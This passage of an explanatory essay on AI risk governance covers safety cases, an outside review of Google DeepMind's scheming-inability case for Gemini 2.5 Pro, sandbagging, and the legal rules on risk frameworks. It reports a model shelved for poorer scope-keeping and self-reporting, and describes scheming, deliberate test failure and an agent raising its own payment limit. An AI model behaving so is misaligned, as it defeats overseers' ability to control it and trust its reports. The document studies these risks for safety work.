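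OpenAI's next decision was the opposite. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, not because it had reached a new capability threshold. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the evaluations tested whether the model stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions. A framework built around dangerous abilities also needs such tests, since a model can become less trustworthy without becoming more capable.

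### Safety cases

A safety case sets out the reasons for considering a system safe in a form that other people can check. It starts with a claim and breaks it down by argument into smaller claims, which the writers support with evidence. They also record objections that could overturn a step, which specialists call defeaters. A very small safety case for the payment agent might look like this:

| Part | Example |
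|---|---|
| Claim | The agent cannot send more than $50,000 of the company's money in a day |
| Argument | Every payment goes through one bank account, and the bank's software enforces a daily limit |
| Evidence | The account settings, and a test in which the bank refused a larger total |
| Objection | The agent might log in to the bank and raise the limit |

The company has to answer the objection before it can rely on the claim, for instance by showing that only two managers can change the limit. Large safety cases need many such steps. Touzet and colleagues point out that strong confidence in the main claim requires very strong confidence in each part. If a case depends on ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

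Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main claim is that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Google DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini lacks at least one of these. It supports the first premise with published research and its own threat modelling, and the second with tests.

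Six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's safety case for about one day a week over three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, a paper for ICML in July 2026, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) praised the company for publishing the case and called the evaluations thoughtful. But they could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on a release or meant it only as research. The case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition, which included any incident with losses above $1 billion. The case also did not make clear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

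The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more, though nobody was hiding anything. Their other example, a 2012 software error at the trading firm Knight Capital, cost more than $460 million, which is below their own $1 billion threshold. But the CrowdStrike example alone shows that ordinary checks can miss a change that does severe damage.

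The reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if a claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini lacked the abilities on these particular tasks, but weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use. One reason was that Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, where a model fails on purpose. Suppose a model without the ability fails a test 95% of the time, and a model with it fails 5% of the time. After a failure, someone who started out undecided should be 95% sure that the model lacks the ability. If there is an even chance that a capable model would sandbag, they should be only 64% sure. The reviewers gave no such figures because they thought the inputs too subjective.

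They also wrote three opposing cases, arguing that the tests can't support the claim, that human oversight is weaker than the case assumes, and that testing a product isn't enough without checks on the organisation that makes it. The reviewers applied the standards for a real release decision, which may be harsh if the document was only a research exercise. But a developer that relied on such a case would need to answer all three objections.

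### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, whose accident theory is the basis of STPA, objects that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and unconsciously disregard the rest. She thinks they should try to show that it is unsafe instead.

One response is to make searching for objections part of the method, as Barrett and colleagues did by listing defeaters and writing opposing cases. This helps only if somebody takes the objections seriously. Google DeepMind listed several defeaters to its own case but still concluded that the case would hold in the near future, without estimating the remaining risks or explaining why they were acceptable.

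Another reply is to give the job to outsiders. Barrett and colleagues followed Leveson's advice to begin by trying to show that the model was not safe to deploy. Their findings suggest that this works but is slow. A single round took about four person-months, with little contact with the developer, whereas SecureBio had only 18 days to test GPT-6.2 Astra and write its report. An outside review as long as Barrett and colleagues' would have to start well before a model is finished.

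Touzet and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the review, reply that a safety case should not be the only assessment. They argue that developers should search for routes to harm and estimate the risks separately from the safety case, then use the results in it. This answers Leveson's objection better than the other replies do, because the people doing the search have no conclusion to defend. A separate search also makes it easier to notice a danger that the safety case leaves out.

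### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now push developers to write down how they assess risk:

| Rules | What they ask of developers of the most capable models |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | A safety and security framework, modelling of systemic risks, and a justification for accepting the risks that remain |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework for assessing, managing and reducing catastrophic risks, and regular summaries for the state of the risks from internal use |
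| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published safety framework |

The California and New York laws also require developers to report serious incidents. None of the three sets a maximum probability of harm. The EU Code goes furthest by calling for developers to define what risk they would accept and explain why a model meets that standard, but the developer still chooses the standard. The rules also don't prescribe a method for calculating risk. A developer could use fault trees, expert panels or test scores with a written judgement, and two developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model while both complied.

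This flexibility is useful because a method fixed in law today could soon be out of date, but it makes the published frameworks hard to compare. For example, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" in its framework, and a reader cannot tell whether another company's margins are larger.

### Who sets the limit and who checks

In nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicine, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, weighing it against the benefits. Companies must then show that their products are safe enough, and inspectors check this. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan contrasts this with AI, where developers mostly govern themselves. The new laws have since made some of the developers' promises compulsory, but developers still set the limits on risk.

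Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set limits, because the public bears much of the risk. Another, practical reason is that no single developer can control the total risk. If ten developers each accept a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the total chance is nearly 10% a year, even though each developer may think its own 1% reasonable. A regulator could set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among the companies, but it would have to decide whose share to reduce when new companies enter.

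Touzet and colleagues describe one possible division of labour, in which developers estimate the risk, independent experts audit the estimates and regulators compare them with a limit set in advance. Developers have to do much of the estimating because they know their models best, but they also benefit from a low estimate. The US Navy handles a similar conflict of interest in its submarine programme by separating responsibility for design, for materials, and for building and testing, so that each group can check the others. A submarine cannot be certified without verifiable evidence, even if its builders are highly skilled.

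At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group is separate from the leaders who make the final decision, but both belong to the company. Outside testers such as SecureBio supply evidence but cannot stop a release. Barrett and colleagues suggest giving trusted reviewers controlled access to confidential material, with more access for more dangerous uses. Even before governments agree on a limit, these reviewers could check whether a developer's evidence supports its estimate.
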